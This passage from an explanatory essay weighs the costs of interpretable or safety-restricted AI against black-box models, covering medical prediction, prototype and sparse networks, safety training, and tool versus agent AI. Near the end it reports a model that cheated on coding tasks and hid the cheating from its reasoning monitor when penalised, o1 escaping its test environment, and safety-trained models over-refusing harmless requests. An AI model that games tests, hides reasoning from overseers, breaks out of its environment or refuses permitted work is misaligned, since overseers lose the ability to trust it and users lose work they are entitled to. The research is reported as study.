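| Death in intensive care | 0.646 | 0.681 (boosted trees) | 0.476 |
| Opioid misuse | 0.909 | 0.907 (logistic regression) | 0.907 |

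On the surgery records, the network took 703 seconds to train and the boosted trees took 14. A hospital choosing by accuracy or computing time would have had little reason to pick deep learning for any of the first four tasks. The case for logistic regression was also weak, because black-box models won all four. A simple model tied with the networks only on opioid misuse, which had more than 140,000 cases.

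Deep networks did better in *Dynamic Predictions of Postoperative Complications* (2020), which compares them with logistic regression on nine outcomes after surgery. Both methods used the same information, except that the networks received minute-by-minute signals from the operation, while logistic regression received summaries of them. With all the data, the networks predicted long stays in intensive care with an AUC of 0.92, compared with 0.88 for logistic regression.

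Part of the networks' lead may have come from curves and combinations that plain logistic regression can't represent, rather than from the minute-by-minute signals. When the models used only the signals, the gap shrank to 0.89 against 0.87, and the networks also beat logistic regression on all nine outcomes when both used only facts known before surgery. A GAM can represent curves, so it might have performed closer to the networks.

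### One network for many predictions

A general network can also be cheaper when many users share it. Suppose a readable model for one outcome takes $50,000 of analysts' time, while a general network costs $5 million to train and $5,000 to adapt to each outcome. A hospital that wants ten predictions would pay $500,000 for readable models and just over $5 million for its own network. If 100 such hospitals shared one network, they would pay $10 million in total, compared with $50 million for 1,000 readable models.

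The Google study used the same record format to predict deaths, readmissions, long stays and which of about 14,000 diagnosis codes a patient would have at discharge. Building a separate points table for each code would be impractical.

Later researchers trained networks to be shared in this way, borrowing the method behind language models. CLMBR, a network trained on the records of about 2.5 million patients at Stanford, learned by predicting the next entries in a patient's record, much as a language model predicts the next word. It turns each record into a list of numbers, and a hospital then fits a small model to those numbers for each outcome it cares about. *CEHR-XGPT* (2025) reports how CLMBR compared with models built separately for each task:

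| Task | CLMBR | Boosted trees | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admission to intensive care | 0.848 | 0.799 | 0.701 |
| Long hospital stay | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.704 |
| Return within 30 days | 0.810 | 0.741 | 0.751 |
| New diagnosis (average of six) | 0.707 | 0.719 | 0.749 |

The shared network did much better on the first three tasks, which involve predicting how a hospital stay will go. But plain logistic regression did best on average at predicting new diagnoses. For coeliac disease, its AUC was 0.758, while CLMBR's was 0.557, hardly better than guessing.

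Newer shared networks are stronger. In *One Loss to Rule Them All* (2026), which includes tests on patients at a large urban medical centre, a network called MOTOR had an AUC of 0.963 for predicting death, compared with 0.875 for XGBoost. Its AUC was also 0.077 higher for predicting long stays. For stroke, the two were almost equal, at 0.869 and 0.872. The comparison has no GAM, so it doesn't show how far behind a readable model would be. A hospital manager who bought such a network today to predict deaths could reasonably cite accuracy as the reason, but these results weren't available to anyone buying one in 2018.

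Sharing a network also has costs that the arithmetic above leaves out. A network trained at one hospital may not suit another's patients. *A Multi-Center Study on the Adaptability of a Shared Foundation Model* (2023) tests a Stanford network on records from a children's hospital and from intensive care elsewhere, with and without further training on local records. A hospital that needs the further training has to pay for the staff and computing to do it.

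Readable models can also be built automatically. A hospital could run the same EBM program on 100 outcomes overnight, but somebody would then have to read 100 sets of curves, and a readable model loses much of its advantage if nobody has time to read it. The extra work of checking readable models may last longer than the extra work of building them, because automation reduces the work of building faster than the work people do to check.

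The same logic applies well beyond hospitals. OpenAI said in October 2025 that 800 million people used ChatGPT, its chatbot, every week, and general-purpose systems have spread further since. That figure doesn't show how many firms use language models to make predictions from tables. But a bank that already pays for a general model to draft letters and summarise documents can try it on a spreadsheet at very little extra cost. It may do so even if an EBM would be slightly more accurate, because someone would have to learn to build one.

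### Paying for future accuracy

Deep networks also tend to gain more from additional data. Chen and colleagues at the Mayo Clinic tested this on the surgery records by training models on a tenth of the patients and then on all of them.

| Model | AUC with 1,340 patients | AUC with 13,399 patients |
|---|---|---|
| Simple neural network | 0.742 | 0.795 |
| Boosted trees | 0.804 | 0.822 |
| Logistic regression | 0.728 | 0.735 |

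The network gained 0.053, about three times as much as the boosted trees and more than seven times as much as logistic regression. But the trees did better with 1,340 patients than the network did with all 13,399. A hospital that needed a model in 2019 should have chosen the trees, though an investor who expected hospitals to pool millions of records might still have backed the network.

A seven-line points table improves little after the first few thousand cases, because those are enough to set its points and the table can't represent additional patterns. A network with millions of weights can keep improving with more data, provided that the data contains more patterns to learn. If the outcome is mostly noise, extra data soon stops helping either kind of model.

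Text contains a great many patterns for a model to learn. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that a language model's loss (its error in predicting the next word) fell by about 11% with each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train it, if that power was used efficiently. Developers could therefore estimate the benefit of a larger model before paying for it, which made very large investments easier to justify.

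On this account, accuracy mattered a great deal, but mainly the accuracy people expected later and on other kinds of data. Spending on language models then paid for chips, software and engineering that also helped researchers develop neural networks for tables, including the recent tabular foundation models. Researchers who improved EBMs or optimal trees had no comparable industry support.

### Something to sell

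Rudin attributes deep learning's adoption to profit rather than accuracy. A company can charge for every prediction from a secret model, but she sees no clear way to make money from three published rules that anyone can copy.

A company could keep its rules secret, but a very simple model is hard to protect. A rival who knew the seven conditions in the seven-line loan table and could see applicants' scores could work out all the points with only eight made-up applicants. The first would meet none of the conditions, and the other seven would each meet a different one. Copying a large network's behaviour from its outputs takes far more queries, and the copy will usually be imperfect.

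Rudin gives the example of BreezoMeter, a company that sold air-quality predictions. During the California wildfires of 2018, Google used the company's model, which rated the air as good while other models rated it as dangerous and people were finding ash on their cars. The US Environmental Protection Agency had a free, well-tested index that would have given a reliable answer. Rudin suspects that the company might never have developed its product if forced to reveal how it worked. That is a guess, but the case shows that a large, technically skilled buyer can choose a secret product when a good free one exists.

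Companies sometimes defend secrecy by arguing that people would game a published model. Rudin replies that a model people can game is probably badly designed, since raising a credit score should require becoming a safer borrower. This argument holds for only some of the model's inputs. Paying off debt does make a borrower safer, but putting off a new card application until her loan comes through improves her score in the seven-line table without making her more likely to repay.

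The bigger problem with the profit explanation is that it applies to secret models of every kind. FICO has sold secret scorecards for decades, and Epic's first sepsis model was a logistic regression, so neither company needed deep learning to have something to sell. Deep learning also spread partly because companies gave so much of it away. Google and Facebook publicly released TensorFlow and PyTorch, their software for building networks, and researchers often published trained networks. Secrecy can explain why a court or a hospital has a model it can't inspect, but it is a poor explanation of why so many of those models are now neural networks.

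### What researchers learned to use

Rudin also blames training and software. She says researchers are trained in deep learning but not in interpretable machine learning, and the standard toolkits offer few useful ways to build or inspect interpretable models. A new hospital analyst, for example, will naturally use the methods taught at university.

In her 2025 essay on Breiman, Rudin traces the problem further back, to habits in both statistics and machine learning. Statisticians often used simple linear models to explain how data had arisen, without checking how well the models predicted. Machine-learning researchers cared about prediction and used complex models even where simpler ones would have predicted as well. Few people in either group tried to build models that were both readable and as accurate as possible. Many machine-learning researchers also worked on images, where complex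 methods were more accurate, and the field was slow to notice that this advantage didn't carry over to noisy tabular data.

A shortage of tools for interpretable models is a plausible explanation, but it has limits. Logistic regression has long been a standard method in medical research, and free software for it is widely available. Free software for rule lists and EBMs has also existed for years, so a shortage might explain why analysts ignored EBMs in 2015, but it explains less now. Habit probably matters more. An analyst who already knows how to train boosted trees or a network has little reason to learn another method unless somebody asks her for a readable model.

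Published comparisons may have strengthened the habit. Chen and colleagues at the Mayo Clinic complain that studies of deep learning sometimes hide the competing models or train them badly. The Google study's main results listed 0.95 for the networks and 0.85 for the model they were compared with in predicting deaths, and only the supplement showed that logistic regression could nearly match the networks. If hospitals and researchers chose deep learning after reading such results, accuracy did influence them, but the advantage they read about partly disappeared in a fair comparison.

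Many scientists also believe that black boxes find patterns that people would miss. Rudin answers that if a pattern is important enough to improve a black box's predictions, a readable model might find it too. But a GAM, which is one kind of readable model, can't use a pattern that depends on five measurements at once.

### Explanations that removed an objection

Post hoc explanations gave buyers an answer to the complaint that nobody could follow the model. FICO's challenge required only these explanations, and the Google study offered them too. The study's example is a woman with advanced breast cancer who died ten days after she was admitted to hospital. One day into her stay, the networks put her risk of dying there at 19.9%, while the logistic regression with chosen columns put it at 9.3%. A figure highlights the parts of her record that influenced the prediction, such as notes about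 fluid and infection around her lungs. A doctor would find these reasons convincing. But the highlighted reasons came from separate networks, each trained on one type of data, which performed differently from the full networks that earned the high AUCs.

Explanations probably helped sales by removing an objection for people who already wanted a black box because they thought it was more accurate or took less work. Even a convincing explanation isn't a reason to want a black box, since a buyer who could get a readable model for the same price wouldn't need the explanation. Explanations also came too late to start the trend, as LIME appeared in 2016, four years after the ImageNet result.

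### Courts that paid for no extra accuracy

COMPAS helps to separate these explanations because courts paid for it even though three simple rules did about as well on the Florida records.

Most of the explanations above don't fit COMPAS. It doesn't deal with images or text, and it didn't improve through more data and computing. Rudin points out that experts designed it from surveys and their own knowledge, without machine learning. Engineers' knowledge of deep learning therefore doesn't explain why people bought it. It doesn't save labour either, since its long form takes far more work than looking up the few facts that the three rules need. And the Wisconsin court didn't insist on an explanation of the score.

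That leaves profit and a version of the generality argument as explanations. A company had a product to sell and could pay people to promote it and to support the courts that used it. The same product also served for several decisions, from bail to parole. Rudin notes, in comparing the two models, that COMPAS comes as part of software the justice system already uses. Officials who see a score in software they already use may never compare it with anything else. Epic's sepsis model reached hospitals in much the same way, through their records system.

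COMPAS is a flawed test, though, because courts were using it before Angelino and colleagues published the three rules in 2017, so the first buyers didn't turn down an equally accurate alternative. Rudin claims that the evidence since then hasn't changed the justice system's "momentum" towards proprietary models, but a court that already uses COMPAS might keep it just to avoid retraining its staff and rewriting its procedures.

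The spread of the charity-funded Public Safety Assessment suggests that courts don't prefer secret models as such. Like COMPAS, it had an organisation behind it that could persuade officials and help them get started, whereas the three-rule list had a research paper and some free code. Selling a secret model can pay for that kind of organisation, but so can a grant or a government budget.

Neither COMPAS nor the Public Safety Assessment is a neural network, so they can't show why deep learning spread to tabular data. A better test would be a hospital that tried a deep network and a readable model on its own records, found no difference in accuracy, and bought the network anyway. The Mayo Clinic's opioid project found such a tie, 0.909 against 0.907, but it was a research comparison, not a purchase. Purchases that follow a tie will probably become harder to find. A bank that buys a tabular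 foundation model today may get better predictions, less work for its analysts and support from a supplier, and its managers may not know which of these persuaded them.

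## What does a restriction cost where deep learning leads?

Restricted models for images and text are usually less accurate or need more computing, by an amount that depends heavily on how much of the model the restriction covers. Networks that identify a bird by matching it to stored photographs often lose a few percentage points of accuracy. Language models with connections sparse enough for people to trace need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing to perform as well as ordinary ones. Safety training has much smaller drawbacks, but it can damage a model's reasoning and make it refuse harmless requests.

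Lower capability, extra computing and refused tasks are different kinds of drawback, and they affect different people. The developer pays for the extra computing, at least at first, while users get worse answers and refusals.

### Birds that look like other birds

ProtoPNet, which Rudin helped to develop, is a well-known attempt to make an image network readable without losing accuracy. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) describes the network, which identifies a bird's species in four steps.

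1. An ordinary image network divides the photograph into a 7-by-7 grid and produces a list of numbers for each square.
2. The model compares every square with its prototypes, ten for each of 200 species. Each prototype comes from a patch of a training photograph, such as a woodpecker's head.
3. For each prototype, the model keeps the score of the square that matches it best.
4. It multiplies these scores by weights and adds them up for each species. The species with the highest total wins.

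The score for a match is

similarity = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

Here d is the distance between the square's numbers and the prototype's, and ε is a tiny constant that keeps the score finite. If ε is 0.0001, a squared distance of 1 gives a score of about 0.7, and a squared distance of 0.01 gives about 4.6. In one photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, the head matched one prototype with a score of 6.5, and the wing matched another with a score of 4.4.

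Training moves the squares of each photograph closer to prototypes of the right species and away from the others. The computer then replaces each prototype with the nearest real patch from the same species, so that a person can look at it. These are the percentages of birds that ProtoPNet identified correctly when built on six different networks, compared with the same networks unrestricted:

| Underlying network | ProtoPNet | Unrestricted |
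|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 76.1 | 74.6 |
| VGG-19 | 78.0 | 75.1 |
| ResNet-34 | 79.2 | 82.3 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.0 | 81.5 |
| DenseNet-121 | 80.2 | 80.5 |
| DenseNet-161 | 80.1 | 82.2 |

ProtoPNet was more accurate than the unrestricted versions of the two weakest networks and less accurate than those of the other four. The best ProtoPNet scored about two points below the best of the six unrestricted networks. Chen and colleagues added up the scores of three ProtoPNets and reached 84.8% accuracy, close to the 85.1% of a strong unrestricted model. But that takes roughly three times the computing and leaves a reader with up to 6,000 prototypes. Combining three unrestricted networks would probably have improved their accuracy too.

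In later results, the accuracy lost to a restriction depends on which network the researchers started from. *ProtoQuant* (Janusz, Wróbel and colleagues, 2026) collects scores for the same bird species. An unrestricted ResNet-50 is 84.5% accurate, and the restricted versions range from 82.0% to 85.9%, roughly a tie. A newer network, ConvNeXt-Tiny, reaches 88.4% unrestricted, while three earlier restricted versions of it reach 81.5% to 84.3%. On dog breeds, the unrestricted network scores 92.0%, and two of those versions score about 80%. As with tabular foundation models, better black boxes widened a gap that had nearly closed.

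Janusz and colleagues' own method seems to lose less accuracy. In a separate test, their ConvNeXt-Tiny version was 87.9% accurate on birds. The method leaves the underlying network unchanged and replaces only the last stage, so training it also takes little compute. However, most of this work uses a few hundred similar categories. Janusz and colleagues say that prototype models typically struggle on ImageNet, the much larger collection of photographs behind deep learning's breakthrough, and they list only three of ten models as working there. For images in general, *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (2025) still describes matching black-box accuracy as an unresolved challenge.

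ProtoPNet is also less readable than a points table. A birdwatcher can see that it matched one wing to another, but the network that turns pixels into numbers is still a black box, so she can't tell whether the match depended on colour, shape or something in the background. Janusz and colleagues report a test in which slight changes to the images cut ProtoPNet's accuracy from 76.4% to 68.2%. Different prototypes often activated even when the altered area should have been irrelevant. Their own model's accuracy fell only from 87.9% to 86.2%, so newer designs have reduced this problem.

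### Concepts that carry hidden information

A concept bottleneck model must describe an image in terms people know before classifying it. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues introduced the modern version in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020). To identify a bird, one network estimates 112 attributes, such as wing colour and bill shape, and a second, simpler model predicts the species from those estimates alone. If the first network mistakes a black wing for a brown one, a birdwatcher can correct that estimate and get a new prediction.

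When Koh and colleagues trained both parts together, the model got 19.9% of birds wrong, compared with 17.5% for an unrestricted network. They also trained a bottleneck model to grade arthritis from knee X-rays, using features that radiologists look for, such as bone spurs. Its typical error was slightly smaller than the unrestricted model's, 0.418 against 0.441 on the grading scale. So the restriction may not reduce accuracy when experts have already named most of the features that matter, though the builder has to pay people to label those features in the training images.

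The main weakness is that the estimates can contain more information than their labels describe. The first network usually passes on probabilities rather than yes-or-no answers. It might report a 62% chance of a brown wing for one species and 63% for another, and the second model could learn to use that difference to tell the species apart, even though it has nothing to do with wings. A person who reads "brown wing, 62%" would not notice that the number also helps identify the species.

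Mahinpei and colleagues showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) that a model's concept predictions can carry information beyond the concepts themselves. They used a network that gave only the probability that a handwritten digit was a 4 and the probability that it was a 5. For any other digit, both answers are no, and those answers don't indicate whether the digit is odd or even. Yet a second model could predict this from the exact probabilities better than by guessing.

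Training the two parts together makes such leaks easier, because the first network can adjust its estimates to suit the second. When Koh and colleagues trained the parts separately, the error on birds rose to 24.0%. Some of the four-point improvement from joint training may therefore have come from hidden information. Rounding every estimate to yes or no would block most leaks, but it would also discard real uncertainty, so a bottleneck that people can fully trust probably reduces accuracy by more than the headline figure.

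### Removing most of a language model's connections

Text can't be described by a short list of attributes, as a bird can, so Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI restricted the connections between neurons instead (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). In an ordinary language model, each neuron connects to thousands of others and takes part in many unrelated tasks. The researchers forced most of the weights to zero by keeping only the largest after each training step, and they gradually reduced the number they kept over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

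The researchers trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to close quoted text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they used a computer to search for the smallest part of the model that could still give the right answer a probability of about 86% when everything else was frozen at its average value. These parts, called circuits, had about one-sixteenth as many connections in sparse models as in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

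The circuit for quotation marks has only nine connections. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another distinguishes single from double. A later component uses the first signal to locate the opening mark and copies the second signal to the end of the text, where the model uses it.

A second circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It averages a signal from the opening brackets over all the preceding text, so Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close a nested list wrongly. The prediction was correct, and ordinary models of similar capability made the same mistake. This is good evidence for the safety case because the researchers found the fault by reading the model, much as earlier researchers had found the asthma rule.

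A sparse model takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computing to train and to run as an ordinary model of the same capability. Modern chips multiply solid blocks of numbers, so with a sparse model they spend most of their work multiplying by zero. The parts of a chip that could skip the zeros are much slower. On Nvidia's H100, they do about 60 trillion operations a second, compared with 989 trillion for the parts that multiply blocks.

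Gao and colleagues expect better engineering to make these models more efficient, but conclude that they can never be as efficient as ordinary ones and are unlikely ever to reach frontier capability. The trade-off between capability and interpretability did improve with size. When they made a model wider but kept the same number of non-zero weights, it predicted code better and its circuits became smaller. But they found it hard to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and they haven't shown that the method works on models trained on more than code.

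Interpreting the models also takes people's time. The researchers spent about a day on each of three circuits, chosen because they looked simple. More recent work has automated some of the reading. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial share of the remaining weights can be explained one at a time, far more than in Pythia-70m, an ordinary model with about 70 million weights. This strengthens the case that sparse models are readable but doesn't reduce the resources they require.

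A developer could avoid most of the drawbacks of a restriction by keeping the ordinary model and training a sparse one alongside it, with "bridges" that translate between the two. In an early test, Gao and colleagues changed the sparse model's signal for single or double quotation marks and translated the change to the ordinary model, which then became much more likely to choose the other mark. They suggest training such sparse models only on narrow subjects that matter for safety, such as deception. But users would still rely on the ordinary model. The sparse one would be a kind of post hoc explanation, so Rudin's objection that an explanation can give the wrong reasons would apply.

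### A language model built around concepts

Guide Labs, a start-up, uses a looser restriction that is much cheaper. An ordinary language model turns the text so far into a list of numbers and passes it directly to the stage that chooses the next word. Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025), in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, cut that connection and put a layer of concepts in its place. The model estimates how strongly each concept is present, and only the concepts feed into the choice of word:

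score of a word = sum over concepts of (strength of the concept × its effect on that word)

If the concept "legal" has a strength of 0.8 and an effect of 2.5 on the word "court", it adds 2.0 to that word's score, and an engineer who sets its strength to zero removes exactly 2.0. The model learns some concepts from labels and others without them. The labels indicate only that a concept occurs somewhere in a passage, so the model also has to learn which words it applies to.

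To measure how much the concept layer reduces performance, Ismail and colleagues trained models of three sizes in two families, each with and without the layer. Average scores on five standard tests were nearly the same with and without it throughout training. The models with the layer had a slightly higher loss, and the proportional difference stayed roughly constant as compute increased. Ismail and colleagues call this a "fixed tax".

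A fixed tax in this sense still costs more dollars as training runs get more expensive. Suppose the concept layer raises the loss by 1%. Kaplan and colleagues found that ten times the computing lowers the loss by about 11%. At that rate, the developer would need about 22% more computing to make up for the concept layer, which is far less than 100 times as much. That would add $22 million to a $100 million training run and $220 million to a $1 billion one.

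In February 2026 Guide Labs released a model with 8 billion weights, trained on 1.35 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). According to the company's *Steerling-8B* (2026), the model has about 33,000 concepts learned from labels, about 100,000 that it learned on its own, and a "residual" for information the concepts don't capture. Its average score over seven benchmarks was higher than those of Llama 2 7B and DeepSeek 7B, and close to those of models trained with two to ten times as much computing.

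These scores show that a concept-based model can work at this size, but they are poor evidence of how much the concepts reduce performance. Llama 2 and DeepSeek 7B date from 2023, and methods and training data have improved since then. A fair test would compare Steerling-8B with an otherwise identical model that lacks the concept layer. The paired models are closer to such a test, but they only show the effect up to the sizes the company trained, and 8 billion weights is small by current standards.

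The residual is the part of the model that people can't read. Guide Labs reports that concepts account for more than 84% of the contributions to the model's word choices, which leaves less than 16% for the residual. The readable share may be well below 84%, because that figure includes the discovered concepts, which make up about three quarters of all the concepts. People have to work out afterwards what the discovered concepts mean.

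Guide Labs also found that removing the residual from the finished model had little effect on several benchmarks. But *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, from June 2026, reports that a model trained without a residual from the start performs much worse. Both results could be right if the residual helps the model learn, or if it matters for abilities that those benchmarks don't measure. Either way, keeping the loss in performance small seems to depend on leaving the model a residual that people can't interpret.

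A forum post about the model, also titled *Steerling-8B*, objects that training concepts to match labels could make a model look interpretable without the concepts affecting its decisions. This is only partly right, because each concept's strength enters the sum that picks the word, so changing it changes the output. But nothing guarantees that the signal called "legal" carries only legal meaning, and it could hide other information just as the bird attributes could. Guide Labs reports that the model detects its known concepts with an AUC of 0.962, which shows that the signals track their labels but doesn't rule out this hidden information.

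### What safety training costs

Most developers restrict what a language model does rather than how it is built. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang and colleagues, 2022) reports how one such restriction affected performance. The paper introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. People ranked the model's answers, and training made it more likely to give the kinds of answer they preferred. The model then did worse on some standard tests of reading comprehension and translation. Ouyang and colleagues called this decline an alignment tax, a term researchers were already using.

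OpenAI reduced the loss in test performance by mixing ordinary text into the later training, although the model still trailed the original GPT-3 on a few tests. The extra training took less than 2% of the computing used to train GPT-3. People also preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion, so for ordinary users the restriction was closer to a benefit than a loss. But much of this training taught the model to follow instructions, which customers want anyway, and a restriction that only protects other people may not bring users a similar benefit.

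The best early evidence that safety training harms performance less in larger models comes from Anthropic. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai and colleagues trained models of many sizes in a similar way. The small models got noticeably worse at a range of language tests, while those with 13 billion and 52 billion weights did as well as before or better.

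Safety training again reduced accuracy in reasoning models, which write out long chains of steps before answering. In *Safety Tax* (2025), Huang, Hu and colleagues tested one with 32 billion weights, which gave harmful answers to about 60% of dangerous requests. They then trained it further in two ways and measured its average accuracy on difficult mathematics and science questions.

| Model | Harmful answers | Average accuracy |
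|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 60.4% | 63.4% |
| Trained on safe answers with full reasoning | 30.8% | 56.3% |
| Trained on short refusals | 0.8% | 32.5% |

The safest version of this fairly large model lost about half of its accuracy, so size alone doesn't prevent a large loss. But the training method was crude. The short refusals came with almost no reasoning, and the model may have learned to reason less about everything. In *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025), Xue and Mirzasoleiman limited safety training to small, simple changes in the weights. This made models about as safe as full retraining did, with little or no loss of reasoning ability. Much of the accuracy loss in the table therefore seems to come from the training method rather than from safety itself.

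### Keeping the reasoning readable

People can check a reasoning model by reading its written steps, and a few experiments show how keeping those steps readable affects performance. When the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model in 2025, the model's reasoning tended to mix languages. DeepSeek added a reward for sticking to one language and reported a slight drop in performance, which it accepted because people found the result easier to read.

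A more radical alternative is to let the model reason in numbers instead of words. Hao and colleagues (2024) tried this on GPT-2, a small model from 2019, in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*. On a set of logic puzzles that need planning, the model solved 97.0% when it reasoned in numbers and 77.5% in words. On school mathematics, it solved 34.1% in numbers and 42.9% in words, but reasoning in words took about three times as many steps. So readable reasoning lowers accuracy on some tasks and raises it on others, and it usually takes more computing. These GPT-2 results are weak evidence of how a frontier model would compare.

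A model's reasoning can be readable and still misleading. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker and colleagues at OpenAI studied a model that cheated on programming tasks and often said so in its reasoning. When they penalised it for writing about cheating, it learned to cheat without saying so. They recommend that developers avoid training the reasoning to look good, even if the model improves less as a result, and call this loss a "monitorability tax".

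OpenAI later found a case where developers can make a model's reasoning easier to monitor by using more computing, without losing capability. In *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025), Guan and colleagues compared models of different sizes that reasoned for different lengths of time. A smaller model that reasoned for longer could match the capability of a larger one that reasoned briefly, and its reasoning gave a monitor more information, but it used more computing overall. A bank that wanted to check its AI agent's reasoning could therefore keep the same capability but would pay more for every task. Guan and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning at the scale then in use did not make reasoning much harder to monitor. These findings are among the few on readable reasoning that come from frontier models.

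### Refused tasks

A mathematics test doesn't measure refusals, so a model can become less useful without any measurable loss of capability. *XSTest* (Röttger et al., 2023) contains 250 harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process (stop a running program). Llama 2, with the instructions its developer recommended, refused 38% of them outright. The questions are meant to provoke mistaken refusals, so the rate in ordinary use would be far lower.

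Anthropic has measured how much safety filters increase refusals and computing on real traffic. Its *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes filters that check requests and answers for help with weapons such as dangerous pathogens. An early version refused far too many requests. The improved version raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points and the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports a newer system that refuses 0.05% of requests and needs about one-fortieth of the computing of a comparable filter.

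Engineers reduced both burdens by building better filters, without needing to make the main model larger. But the average doesn't show how unevenly refusals affect users. Someone drafting letters may never get one of those 500 refusals, while a vaccine researcher might get several in a week, and the restricted model could seem much worse to her than a rival without the filter.

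## Can safety-constrained AI hold its place against less constrained systems?

A restricted AI system can probably keep customers where it does a task nearly as well as its rivals and the buyer would have to pay for much of the harm a less restricted system might cause. It is much less likely to displace the most capable systems through competition alone. On the hardest tasks, buyers can lose more from a restriction than they gain from the added safety, and developers have strong reasons to pursue those tasks.

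### Two proposals for restricted but useful AI

Safety training and filters leave a language model's design mostly unchanged. Some researchers want to restrict AI more deeply than this and still expect people to use it. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes requiring developers of dangerous systems to prove how safe those systems are, or at least to give a reliable numerical estimate of their safety.

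Their design has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier checks the system against both and produces a certificate that outsiders can audit. One of their examples is a system that screens orders for synthetic DNA. The world model would relate the structure of molecules to disease, and the specification would rule out sequences that could help someone make a pathogen. Suppose the specification allowed a risk of one in a million. If the verifier could show only that an order's risk was below one in a thousand, the laboratory wouldn't make the sequence.

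Dalrymple and colleagues think tests alone can't give this kind of assurance. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without a test driver having to intervene, its failure rate is probably below one per million miles, but only while conditions on the road stay the same. Other drivers might become more aggressive around such cars as they get used to them.

Unlike Rudin's approach, this proposal doesn't require people to be able to read the model that makes the decision. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that the rules of chess are much simpler than any program that plays chess well, so a readable description of the world may be easier to build than a readable decision-maker. A black-box neural network could then propose actions, as long as the verifier checked them.

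One argument that safety-constrained AI can compete is partly about cost. Developers have to repeat safety tests for every new model, which tempts them to test less thoroughly, but they could reuse a specification and a verifier. For example, if thorough testing cost $5 million per model, and a verifier cost $50 million to build plus $500,000 for each model it checked, the verifier would be cheaper overall once developers had checked twelve models.

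That saving matters only to a developer who would otherwise have tested thoroughly. It also leaves out lost performance. Dalrymple and colleagues want the world model to err on the side of caution where it can't be exact, so the verifier would reject some harmless plans. This might be a small nuisance for DNA orders. It could be a bigger problem for a household robot, another of their examples, because nobody has a complete model of what could hurt a person at home. A robot that needed a proof of safety before it moved might seldom move. Their position paper doesn't measure this loss, but it does suggest that narrower products, such as verified remote off-switches, may be feasible even if the most ambitious ones are not.

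In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues propose building a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts but doesn't act or have goals of its own. One part generates theories that could explain the available data. Another answers questions by weighing those theories, and gives an explicit estimate of its uncertainty.

To keep the system from acquiring goals, they would train it on an objective that doesn't depend on its interactions with the real world. They also consider limiting it to counterfactual questions. An engineer might ask how likely a dam would be to fail if nobody ever saw the answer. A system answering this question has nothing to gain by adjusting its forecast to influence the engineer.

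Bengio and colleagues expect people to use the Scientist AI to speed up research, check the actions of ordinary AI agents, and help build more capable AI safely. As a checker, it wouldn't have to outperform the agents at their tasks. Before an agent deleted a database, for example, the Scientist AI would estimate the chance of serious harm, and other software would block the deletion if the estimate was too high. The company could keep its capable agent but, as with the filters described earlier, would have to pay for extra computing and accept some mistaken refusals. Nobody has yet shown how much computing a Scientist AI would need to check the most capable agents, or how many mistaken refusals would result.

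### Why tools might lose to agents

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the writer Gwern Branwen doubts that AI can stay restricted to "tool AIs", which only classify, predict or advise while people approve and carry out every action. He expects them to be less intelligent, less efficient and less valuable than "agent AIs", which act for themselves.

He argues in part that waiting for people is slow. If an agent takes 1,000 steps to finish a software project and a person needs 30 seconds to approve each one, the approvals take more than eight hours. But a company doesn't have to check every step. If only five steps are hard to reverse, such as deleting files or sending money, approving those takes two and a half minutes. A ban on all independent action would most clearly leave a system unable to compete with an agent, but many useful restrictions are much milder.

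Gwern also argues that agents will learn and think better, because a system that can choose actions can choose what data to study, when to run an experiment and how long to work on a problem. A tool has only the data and time that people give it. This argument is harder to answer, because it implies that a tool would give worse advice even if nobody minded waiting for approvals.

One reply is that a language model gets most of its ability from predicting fixed text and comparatively little from being trained to act. This reply is weaker than it was a few years ago, because developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and receives rewards for success. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, describes it as one of the techniques behind rapid gains in capability. This fits Gwern's prediction, although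 a model can learn from rewards on mathematics problems without controlling anything outside the exercise.

The short post *Tools want to become agents* considers someone who asks a tool AI for the best plan to reach a goal with the resources they have. The AI is one of those resources, so the best plan may be to put it in charge. The post presents this as a fairly weak argument, and the person could refuse. But a company that received such advice every week and saw its competitors following it might eventually accept it.

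*Aren’t AIs just tools?*, from the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives a simpler reason to expect agents, which is that AI companies are trying to build them because users want them. It also cites a test in which OpenAI's o1 model escaped its test environment to fix a broken part of the test, as a sign that training on harder problems can produce initiative that nobody asked for.

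Tools that aren't agents can remain in use despite demand for agents. People still use spreadsheets, which do nothing until someone opens them, because they suit certain jobs. But this doesn't stop anyone from building agents for other jobs.

### Races between developers

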